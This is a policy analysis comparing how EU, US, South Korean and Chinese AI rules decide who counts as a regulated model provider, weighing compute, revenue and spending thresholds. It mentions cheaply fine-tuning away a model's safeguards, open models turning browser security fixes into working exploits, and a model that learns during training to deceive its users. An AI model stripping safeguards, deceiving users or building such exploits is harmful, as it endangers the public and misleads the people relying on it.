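The EU AI Act doesn't specify when somebody who changes another developer's model becomes a provider, but the European Commission's guidelines do. The modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other.

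For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the modifier would need about 3.3 x 10^25 operations to reach the threshold, which would cost $46 million at the same rental price. If the original developer has kept its compute secret, the fallback figure applies and the cost falls to $4.6 million. Modifiers who reach the threshold must document only their own changes and training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier must evaluate and reduce that risk. The Commission concedes that few modifications are this large now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

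The Commission chose a relative test because training a large model on new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. Under a threshold set at a fixed number of operations, the same change could therefore count for a large model but not for a small one. The relative test is a sensible measure of how much a model has changed, but a poor measure of how dangerous it has become. Someone could spend $40 million retraining the frontier model in this example without becoming a provider, while someone who spent $500,000 retraining the university group's model would become one.

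The one-third test is weakest for the removal of safeguards, which takes very little compute and may greatly increase the risk. The Commission's reasoning suggests that the original developer is responsible in this case. The Commission puts duties on those who make large modifications partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of small modifications, including a stranger's removal of its safeguards, and consider them in its own risk assessment. That is close to the rule on derivatives in California's vetoed SB 1047, although the Commission's guidelines don't state it as a rule. The one-third test is also only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a modification that used little compute was significant.

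European law has the same gap between two developers as the American texts, but at a tenth of the scale. Suppose one lab publishes a model trained with 9 x 10^24 operations and a second lab trains it further with another 2 x 10^24. The total exceeds the 10^25 threshold, but neither lab has systemic-risk duties under the indicative test, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute. European law would have covered the first lab in the American example from the start, because that lab used 9 x 10^25 operations.

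### The open-source exemption

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

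| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model under an open-source licence | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
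| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The exemption has two justifications. Open models help research and innovation, and a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use has already disclosed much of what the documentation would contain. The copyright policy and the training-data summary are still required because weights reveal little about the training data, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* points out. A copyright holder therefore cannot tell from a downloaded model whether the developer used their work.

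The European exemption for open models ends at systemic risk because publishing the weights gives outsiders information but doesn't test the model for dangerous abilities or reduce them. Developers can't recall open weights, so the case for requiring those tests is, if anything, stronger before an open release than before a hosted one. The European rule therefore gives the most capable open models no special treatment, while American revenue tests can favour them by accident.

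Many models that people call open source don't qualify. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A model doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence. Developers may still include narrow safety terms that restrict uses that pose a significant risk to the public, as long as the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate.

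The developer must not make money from access to the model either. The European Commission interprets this broadly. A developer fails this condition if it licenses the model free to academics but not to businesses, requires users to buy support before the model will work, or hosts the model only on a website that carries paid advertising. It also fails if it collects users' personal data as a condition of access, unless it needs the data purely for security. A company can still give away a model and sell optional services, such as help with installing it or a premium version with more features. Transactions between microenterprises, the smallest class of firm in EU law, never count as making money from the model.

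None of these conditions depends on the developer's size, though small developers often release models in the way the exemption requires. A very large company can use the exemption for a modest model, and a two-person start-up loses it if it charges for access.

### Designation below the threshold

A compute threshold can miss a model that is more capable than its training compute suggests, most obviously when the model is distilled from another. Under the EU guidelines, a developer that trains a student model need not count the compute used to train the teacher, although it must count the compute used to generate any training data that is not public. A distilled model can therefore come close to its teacher's abilities while staying far below 10^25 operations. New York's 2025 text addressed this by counting some distilled models as frontier models, whereas the EU relies on officials' judgement.

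The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and had met once by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The criteria include the model's results in capability tests, access to tools and number of users, according to the Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models. Under an annex to the act, a model is presumed to have a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

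The criteria for designation do not include the provider's revenue, headcount or legal status. In principle the Commission could designate a university's or an individual's model if it were capable enough. Designation is a useful complement to the compute threshold because it lets the Commission correct the threshold's mistakes by looking at the model.

The system's weakness is that the duties start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the Commission will rarely know much about a small developer's model before release. If the weights are open, the developer could by then do little more than assess a risk it no longer controls. The Commission has also been slow to develop the system further. According to the internal note that LexisNexis describes, work on the systemic-risk criteria became a lower priority for 2026.

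### Lighter paperwork for smaller firms

EU law defines a small or medium-sized enterprise as one with fewer than 250 staff and either at most €50 million in turnover or at most €43 million in assets. Firms that outgrew this definition suddenly faced the same rules as the largest corporations, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a class of "small mid-caps" to the AI Act.

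The omnibus defines the new class using an existing Commission recommendation, which sets limits of 750 staff and either €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. A separate proposal would set higher limits for small mid-caps in other laws. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament committees endorse proposals for simplified rules* (2026) reported that the committees wanted limits of 1,000 staff and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets. Negotiators had provisionally agreed on 1,000 staff by July, according to MLex's *New 'small mid-cap company' category backed by EU lawmakers in committee* (2026). The higher limits would not automatically apply to the AI Act, because the Act refers to the recommendation.

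Nearly all of this relief applies to AI systems (finished products built on models), especially "high-risk" systems used in areas such as recruitment or medical devices. Small and mid-cap firms may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, and they get priority access to an EU-level testing scheme. They can also scale their quality-management procedures to their size, but the same provision requires them to keep the rigour and level of protection that the act demands. A small manufacturer of a high-risk medical product must still show that the product meets the act's requirements, though it can do so in a simpler form.

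The omnibus barely changed the duties of model providers. In the act's chapter on general-purpose models, it amended only a provision on how the Commission assesses voluntary codes of practice. *Recital 109*, an explanatory clause of the act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for simplified ways for small firms to comply and for attention to the provider's size. A recital can guide how courts interpret the act, but it cannot cancel a duty that the articles impose.

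The rules on fines show how little a model provider gains from being small. For most breaches of the rules on AI systems, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Large companies face the higher figure and small firms the lower, and the omnibus extended the lower limit to small mid-caps. For model providers, *Article 101* sets the maximum at the higher figure regardless of size. A firm with €10 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300,000 for a breach involving a high-risk system and up to €15 million for one involving a model. The European Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so the real difference would probably be smaller.

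The funded lab, with 200 employees, no sales and $2 billion to spend, could count as a medium-sized enterprise because a firm needs to meet only one of the two financial limits. That could change if a single investor owned a large share of it. If the AI Act exempted small and medium-sized firms from its systemic-risk duties, the lab would avoid them, as it avoids the heavier American duties. But the act gives such firms only lighter paperwork, mostly for AI systems rather than models, so the lab's model gets the same scrutiny as the large company's.

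Size may still matter in enforcement. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine model providers and to have their models withdrawn. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks with providers as the first choice and formal powers as a backup. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI wants regulators to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

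The Commission's first formal step went wider than that. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the Commission sent questions about safety to some developers of the most advanced models. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a training-data summary or joined the informal talks. Publishing this summary is one of the two main duties that still apply to open-source developers, so small developers can't safely assume that nobody will check.

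### The university group and the individual under the AI Act

The university group's model generates text and took 10^24 operations to train, ten times the indicative figure, so it is almost certainly a general-purpose model. The university is a legal person, and by uploading the weights to a public site it would normally place the model on the market. It is harder to decide whether it did so in the course of a commercial activity. The act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and Recital 109 says that people who develop models for research need not comply with model providers' duties. But an open licence lets any company use the model for profit, so research may not be the model's only purpose once it is online.

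If the group worked from a public grant, released the model alongside a paper and sold nothing, it could make a good case that it has no duties. Its case would be much weaker if a company had paid for the release to build products on the model. The group would then need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, but the open-source exemption would cover the other documents. The model's training compute is a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, so the heavier duties could apply only if the model were designated as posing systemic risk.

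A more cautious licence, limited to non-commercial research, would strengthen the group's claim to be outside the act, but the group would lose the open-source exemption. If the claim then failed, it would have to write the full technical documentation that the exemption would have spared it.

The individual's model is in a different class because the original has systemic risk, its developer having used more than 10^26 operations. But the individual's fine-tuning took only about 2 x 10^20 operations, and the one-third test requires at least 3.3 x 10^25, about 170,000 times as many. Under the guidelines, the individual is therefore not a provider and has no duties under the chapter on models, even if the fine-tuning removed every safeguard. Other parts of the act may still apply, such as its new ban on AI tools that create sexual images of real people without their consent.

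A court could disagree with the guidelines and hold that removing the safeguards was itself a significant change. The individual could then reply that a hobbyist's free upload is not a commercial activity, and that Recital 109 also excludes people who develop models for non-professional purposes. If both arguments failed, the individual would go from having no duties to nearly all of them, including evaluations and incident reports that nobody could manage on a $300 budget. The open-source exemption would not help, because the model has systemic risk.

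So the AI Act treats the individual much as SB 53 does, but it requires more of the original developer. If that developer supplied the model in Europe, it had to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks regardless of its revenue, and the guidelines imply that these risks include foreseeable tampering. The effectiveness of this duty depends on whether any safeguard can survive cheap fine-tuning.

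### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses size mainly to decide which foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. Under its enforcement decree, a company without a Korean office must appoint one if it had at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in total revenue in the previous year, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day. A foreign lab with a popular free chatbot would therefore need a representative even if it had no revenue, though the user count may not include people who run downloaded weights on their own machines. Size is a reasonable criterion here because the representative gives Korean officials somebody to contact, which they will need most often for widely used services. The act's safety duties for the largest models depend on training compute, with a threshold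 of 10^26 operations. The EU requires a representative from every foreign model provider, whatever its size, unless the open-source exemption applies.

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023, apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. They define a provider as an organisation or an individual, so neither small size nor academic status exempts a provider. They expressly exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. The measures would therefore cover a student who put a chatbot online for the Chinese public, but not a large company that used the same model only in its own offices. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file details of its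 algorithms with the authorities. The measures fit open-weight releases less well, because the university group and the individual publish files and run no service. The duties would more naturally fall on whoever downloads the weights and builds a public app with them.

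## Is the organisation a better target than the model?

Most of the American laws and bills start with training compute and then add a test of the developer's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should instead start with facts about the organisation, such as its yearly research spending, and address all the developer's risky activities. Their July 2025 proposal covers only the most advanced systems, which five to ten American companies were building at the time. For now, the main purpose of such a law would be to help the government and the public find out how large the risks are.

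They argue that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to a model's abilities, that dangerous abilities are a poor trigger for legal duties, that many risks come from an organisation rather than any one model, and that organisations change more slowly than models. Much of this is persuasive, but only part of it supports a size threshold.

### Why training compute became a weaker proxy

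The supporters of SB 1047 chose the figure of 10^26 operations to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at that level, but the supporters assumed that the next models would be better because their developers had used more compute. American export controls on advanced chips rest on much the same assumption.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models for a different reason. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to work through a problem before answering. On many tasks it did better the longer it worked. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Other leading developers soon adopted the same method.

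A model's ability therefore depends partly on how much computation someone buys when using it. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that might take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. At the rental price used earlier, training would cost $1.4 million instead of $139 million, though each answer would cost more.

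*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) expects people to use this extra computation for a few important tasks at first, and more widely as the methods improve. It suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from the extra computation. The university group's model is exactly at that threshold. An academic project with a slightly larger run and some training in reasoning would come under rules written for frontier models.

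Compute still helps predict how well frontier models perform. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of ability. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute, but much less below it. Models from the same developer could differ about 40-fold in how efficiently they turned compute into performance, and the compute that major developers needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold over the period. On a mathematics test, which some developers may have made a special effort to pass, the 40-fold gap grew to 186-fold.

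So compute was a good guide to which models were most capable overall, but a poor one to whether a given model had a particular skill. That makes it more useful than Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest for their own aim of watching the frontier. It is less useful for a law against releasing models with a specific dangerous skill. The data end only six months after o1 appeared, and Mertens and colleagues' formula for compute leaves out computation at the time of use, so the link between compute and capability at the frontier may well be weaker now.

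### What counts as training compute

A compute threshold also needs an agreed way of counting compute. Developers often train models on synthetic data, which other models produce, and a statute must specify whether the compute used to produce it counts. It must also specify whether to count the work lost when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all of its use might count as training, and its total would rise with its popularity. Ball and Ramakrishnan add a harder case, in which a developer uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design and then trains a powerful successor with too little compute for the law to cover it.

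Experts disagree on some of these questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would not count compute spent on abandoned branches of a training process. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objects that developers could then hide substantial parts of their work from the regulator. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, proposes counting computation that updates the final model or depends on the model's current state. This rule excludes compute used to produce synthetic data that other developers could reuse, whereas the Commission's guidelines count the compute used to produce any training data that isn't public.

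Differences between compute estimates often matter little because regulators usually set thresholds a factor of ten apart. When Erben and colleagues compared two standard ways of estimating compute, one based on the chips and the other on the model's size, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

Sometimes, though, a model's total depends mostly on the counting rule. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 540 times as much computation to generate a move as to train on it. If language models came to learn mainly in this way, counting the computation used to generate their own training data could raise a model's total several-hundred-fold.

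Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to count compute differently, so that a model might be a frontier model in one state but not in another. They also expect developers to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, worry that such a developer might choose a design only because it needs less compute, or stop training early and release a model that makes more mistakes.

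A spending threshold would distort these choices less, because a developer could stay below it only by reducing its total research budget. But Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also insist on some clear numerical threshold, because a test with several qualitative criteria would leave developers unsure whether the law applied to them.

### What compute still does well

Erben and colleagues make the strongest recent case for compute thresholds, partly because they concede so much. They accept that the link between training compute and ability has weakened, and that developers will be tempted to work around any definition of training compute. They would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for a regulator to examine properly, not to measure how dangerous a model is.

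Compute has several advantages for that job. A developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main training run begins whether the total will pass a threshold. An outsider can check the figure without learning how the model works. Using a lot of compute is also expensive, so the duties fall on developers with resources. Erben and colleagues think every other measure does worse on these points, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also ranks compute among the best options.

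Ball had also argued in an earlier essay, Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that developers will try to use less compute even without a legal reason to, because it costs money. They do, but Erben and colleagues observe that the industry has tended to use the savings to train larger models. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024.

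With that growth, a fixed threshold soon covers too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 and that 165 would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They also gave the option of a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as a tenth of the largest known training run.

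A moving threshold would keep the list short, but a model's legal position would then depend on its competitors. If somebody trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and both the large company and the funded lab would lose their duties although neither had changed its model. A rising threshold makes sense if the purpose is to get early warning of new abilities, since regulators would already have had a chance to examine the older models. But a law meant to control an ability known to be dangerous would need its threshold to fall as training methods became more efficient.

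The figures are also hard to check in practice. Cloud companies have records of the large jobs they run, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers are part of the same company as their cloud provider. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators also investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. But Mertens and colleagues found 40-fold differences between models from the same developer, so many honest developers would look suspicious.

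### The incentive not to test

Lawmakers could drop the proxies and regulate any model that has a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this would work yet. Researchers disagree about how to measure some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, and about which results should cause alarm. These properties may also appear in the middle of training, when they are hardest to detect.

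A developer would also have a reason to avoid testing its model. Suppose it suspects that the model could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen. If a bad test result would bring audits and a delayed release, while having no result would bring neither, the developer is better off skipping the test. This would harm everyone else, because the public relies largely on developers' own research to learn about the newest models.

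This is a good argument against making test results the only trigger, but not against using them once something else already requires the developer to run the tests. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written the month after the veto of SB 1047, describes such a system. Every model above a compute threshold would undergo tests for dangerous abilities, and the government would restrict only the models that had them. Start-ups would not have to pay for tests on models that were very unlikely to be dangerous.

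In a footnote, Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a clearly dangerous ability might reasonably trigger some duties, if lawmakers are cautious about it. Their objection leaves open what the first filter should be. A spending threshold could work as well as a compute threshold, since a developer can't avoid either by remaining ignorant about its model. Transformer describes spending as a poorer guide to ability than compute, but offers no figures.

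Changing the trigger alone doesn't remove the incentive. If a law tells large developers to disclose any dangerous abilities they discover, they still do better by discovering none. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sketch of a disclosure rule reduces the problem by requiring developers to report which tests they ran. An explicit duty to test would be stronger, especially if outsiders could repeat the tests. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders can reproduce the results of a risk evaluation, while checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's hardware.

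### Risks that belong to the organisation

Some dangers have little to do with the properties of a finished model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to train powerful models. It might hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such failures. A rule about how developers handle their models would not address any of these problems.

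Other dangers come from combinations. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one model that is very good at acting on its own but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a second, weaker model that has this knowledge. Each might be fairly safe alone but unsafe when used with the other. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, even if the developer trained each with little compute. If a developer uses a model internally, perhaps to trade on financial markets, the risk depends on the staff and software around it.

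Placing duties on the organisation also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and connect them to other software. If every release of a new model requires a report, lawmakers must specify how large a change makes a model new. A developer could instead report at regular intervals on all the models it is training, storing or offering, and report separately before any decision likely to make its models much more capable or create a serious risk.

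Ball and Ramakrishnan find rules about the uses of AI even less suitable for frontier risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can hardly detect this, and may be the ones deceived. Such rules can also cover an enormous number of ordinary businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments when an AI system had a material effect on decisions about jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, even advertising a job on social media might have required an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They do accept ordinary conduct rules.

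This supports duties that cover the whole organisation, but it doesn't show that only large organisations should have them. The funded lab also has algorithms worth stealing, employees who might betray it and models it uses internally. It might well be the easier target because it has fewer security staff.

A law can also regulate the organisation without using an entity-based trigger. For example, it could require any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to protect its secrets and vet its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this design a sensible intermediate step, though they would prefer a trigger based on the organisation. The safety frameworks in recent American laws already work partly this way.

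Other reasons support a size threshold. Regulators have few technical experts and should use them where the stakes are highest, small companies find compliance harder to afford, and the leading developers change slowly enough for legislators to keep track of them. These reasons mostly concern compliance costs and regulators' attention. They would justify sparing a small developer some paperwork, but they are not evidence that its model is safer.

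### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The spending must be on models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, with abilities comparable to a typical person's or better. They offer the wording only as an illustration, and suggest lawmakers could change the amount or count only spending on compute.

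Spending is a better measure than revenue for this purpose because it can cover a lab that sells nothing. The sample trigger also counts planned spending, so the duties can begin before training does.

Even so, the sample trigger could easily miss the funded lab. If the lab spread its $2 billion evenly over three years, it would spend about $670 million a year and never reach the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month spending test would count the whole sum.

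The threshold is also high compared with the cost of training. At the same rental price, the large company's run of 5 x 10^26 operations would cost about $700 million. A lab with a yearly budget of $900 million could match that run by spending most of its budget on it, and still stay below the threshold. Few developers would manage this, because they also have to pay for staff and experiments. But a trigger that can miss a model as large as the leading company's needs to be backed by another measure.

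Spending on AI research would also be hard to measure. A large technology company may have engineers who work on both a general-purpose model and an advertising system, and chips that run experiments at night and serve customers by day. The law would have to specify how much of their cost counts as AI research. These questions matter less for the biggest developers. The large company spends about $10 billion a year on AI, so even a 50 percent error would leave it far above $1 billion.

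A rule that counts affiliates together, like SB 53's, would stop most developers from dividing their spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such tricks to be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

A more serious gap comes from the same change that weakened training compute. The sample trigger counts money spent on developing and training models, but not on running them. If a company downloads an open-weight model and buys a huge amount of computing to improve its answers, it may get abilities the developer never saw in testing, yet spend nothing on research. *Beyond Training* treats developers, deployers, users and those who fine-tune models as separate sources of risk for this reason. Lawmakers could include the cost of running models in the total, but then a company with a modest chatbot and many customers might also qualify.

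Ball and Ramakrishnan claim that an entity-based trigger would need changing much less often than a model-based one. That is plausible for a list of the leading companies, but less so for a dollar figure. When developers increase their training compute four- or five-fold every year, largely by using more chips, they also spend more. A threshold of $1 billion will cover more companies as budgets rise, just as a fixed compute threshold covers more models. Cheaper chips cause the opposite error, because a developer can train a more capable model each year without spending more, and so stay under the threshold.

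Compute and spending thresholds miss different developers, so a law could apply to anyone who passes either one. The funded lab would qualify through its training run of 2 x 10^26 operations, even if it spent its money slowly. A company that spent billions on a collection of small reasoning models would qualify through its budget, even if no single model passed 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention triggers of this kind, as well as ones that require a developer to pass both tests. Requiring both would exclude every developer that either test misses, so it suits lawmakers whose main worry is covering too many developers.

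### When the spending stops

A yearly spending test can also stop covering a developer while it still holds a dangerous model. Suppose a developer spends $1.5 billion on research in 2027, trains such a model and then runs out of money. Under the sample trigger, the law would cover it in 2027 because of its planned spending and in 2028 because of the previous year's spending. From January 2029 it would have no duties, even if the weights were still on its servers. A failing company may also be an especially unsafe place to keep them, because it is likely to be losing security staff and looking for things to sell.

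SB 53 avoids part of this problem by covering anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a developer stays covered however little it spends later. But that wording doesn't cover a buyer. An investor who bought the weights from the bankrupt developer and offered the model to customers would have trained nothing and might have no research budget, in which case neither trigger would apply.

One remedy would be for a covered developer's duties to last as long as it holds the weights, and to pass to anyone who acquires the weights from it. This would work for a model that only a few organisations possess, but for an open-weight model it would place a frontier developer's duties on everyone with a copy.

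Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording includes individuals, but our individual with a $300 budget would have to spend more than three million times as much to be covered. They concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law aimed at the largest developers may not be adequate, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for the remaining risks. If only a few smaller firms had such models, a separate entity-based law might cover them. Strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries. They have more confidence in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

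They still think the leading developers would need their own law, because new kinds of risk will probably appear first in the most advanced systems. That is a good reason to watch large developers closely, but it justifies leaving everyone else alone only as long as small releasers can't do comparable harm.

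## Can a small releaser do as much harm as a large one?

The harm a release is likely to do depends on what the model can do, how many people it reaches and whether the releaser can withdraw it. We can roughly estimate the harm from deliberate misuse by multiplying the number of people who would use the model to do harm, the extra damage each could do with its help, and how long they have access to it. The releaser's revenue is a fair guide to how many people a model reaches, but a poor guide to what the model can do or whether anyone can withdraw it.

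### What revenue tracks

A releaser's revenue roughly tracks how widely its models are used if it hosts them, but not if it releases open weights, which people can often download for free. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong said use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were too expensive.

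Revenue can be a badly misleading measure of a company's ability to build capable models. The Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two of the most capable open-weight models of 2026. Mo and Baptista reported for Reuters that Zhipu's revenue was $142 million in the first half of the year, while Anthropic's had reached a yearly rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic's rate is over 200 times Zhipu's, yet Zhipu's models trail the best closed ones by only months. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was about $105 million, according to China Daily (2026), roughly a fifth of the level at which California's heavier duties begin.

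A spending threshold would not necessarily do better. Zhipu spent about $310 million on research and development in the half-year. At that pace, it would stay below the $1 billion a year in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger. Jayapal's market-value test would easily cover the company, which investors briefly valued at more than HK$1 trillion in June.

A releaser can withdraw a model unless it has published the weights, and companies of every size have published weights. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how Meta championed open models in 2024 and then backed away from them, while Baidu moved towards them after DeepSeek's success. Paying customers give a company a reason to keep its weights private, so if anything, companies with high revenue are more likely to make releases they can withdraw.

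A model's reach can also be a misleading guide to the harm it might do, because people choose which models they use. Suppose a hosted service has 100 million users, one in 100,000 wants to do serious harm with it, and the company's monitoring stops 99 of every 100 such people. Ten remain. Now suppose an altered open-weight model has 100,000 downloads, but one downloader in 1,000 has bad intentions, because such people look for a model that won't refuse. That is 100 people, and nobody is monitoring them. These numbers are invented, and others would reverse the result, but a model with a thousandth of the reach could plausibly do more harm.

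### How far open-weight models trail

A small releaser can seldom train a leading model, but it can download a leading open-weight model and pass it on. So what it can offer depends on how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of general ability, then compares the release dates of open and closed models with similar scores. Its *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes a similar comparison for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, including eight that are private so that developers can't easily train for the questions.

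*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested hacking more directly. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a data analyst to ones that need deep expertise, and allowed five attempts at each. It also ran models ten times against a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

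| Measured by | What the tests covered | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
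| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that some open models do better on familiar questions than in real use. AISI's figure probably overstates the lag slightly, because its researchers did not tune the open models for the tests. In 2025 they had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

An open model that trails closed ones by a few months can still be much less capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI does not assume that open models will make the same jumps after the usual delay. By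 August, Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of finding flaws in code, though it lagged at exploiting them, as Mo and Baptista noted.

It hardly matters to the victim of an attack that a better model exists elsewhere. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. At that price, money would not be the obstacle for a novice, though a novice might still fail without the skill of Epoch AI's researchers.

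These open models also needed surprisingly little training compute. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 after training it with about 5.8 x 10^24 operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. At the rental price used earlier, that much compute would cost about $8 million. The model scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than Grok 4, which xAI had released six months earlier after training it with an estimated 86 times as much compute. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error, and the compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but the scores don't reflect such a large difference in training compute.

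Several other leading open models took between 4 and 5 x 10^24 operations to train. All of these are below both the American threshold of 10^26 and the European threshold of 10^25. Our hypothetical individual starts from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but a real person could start from one of these models and escape even a rule that counts the original developer's compute.

### What a small budget buys

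The largest open models need expensive servers, which users can rent, but smaller ones run on home computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card priced under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a model from the Korean company LG scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

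An academic model from Stanford University, the University of Washington and two partners also scored about 60 percent on the same test in January 2025, matching o1-mini, which OpenAI had released the previous September. Models that run on home hardware have improved too. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that fits on a top laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on one widely used index rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's memory stayed the same.

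Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper every year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined test results with price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and competition. Among open-weight models alone, after removing the effect of chip prices, better methods still accounted for about a 3-fold fall each year.

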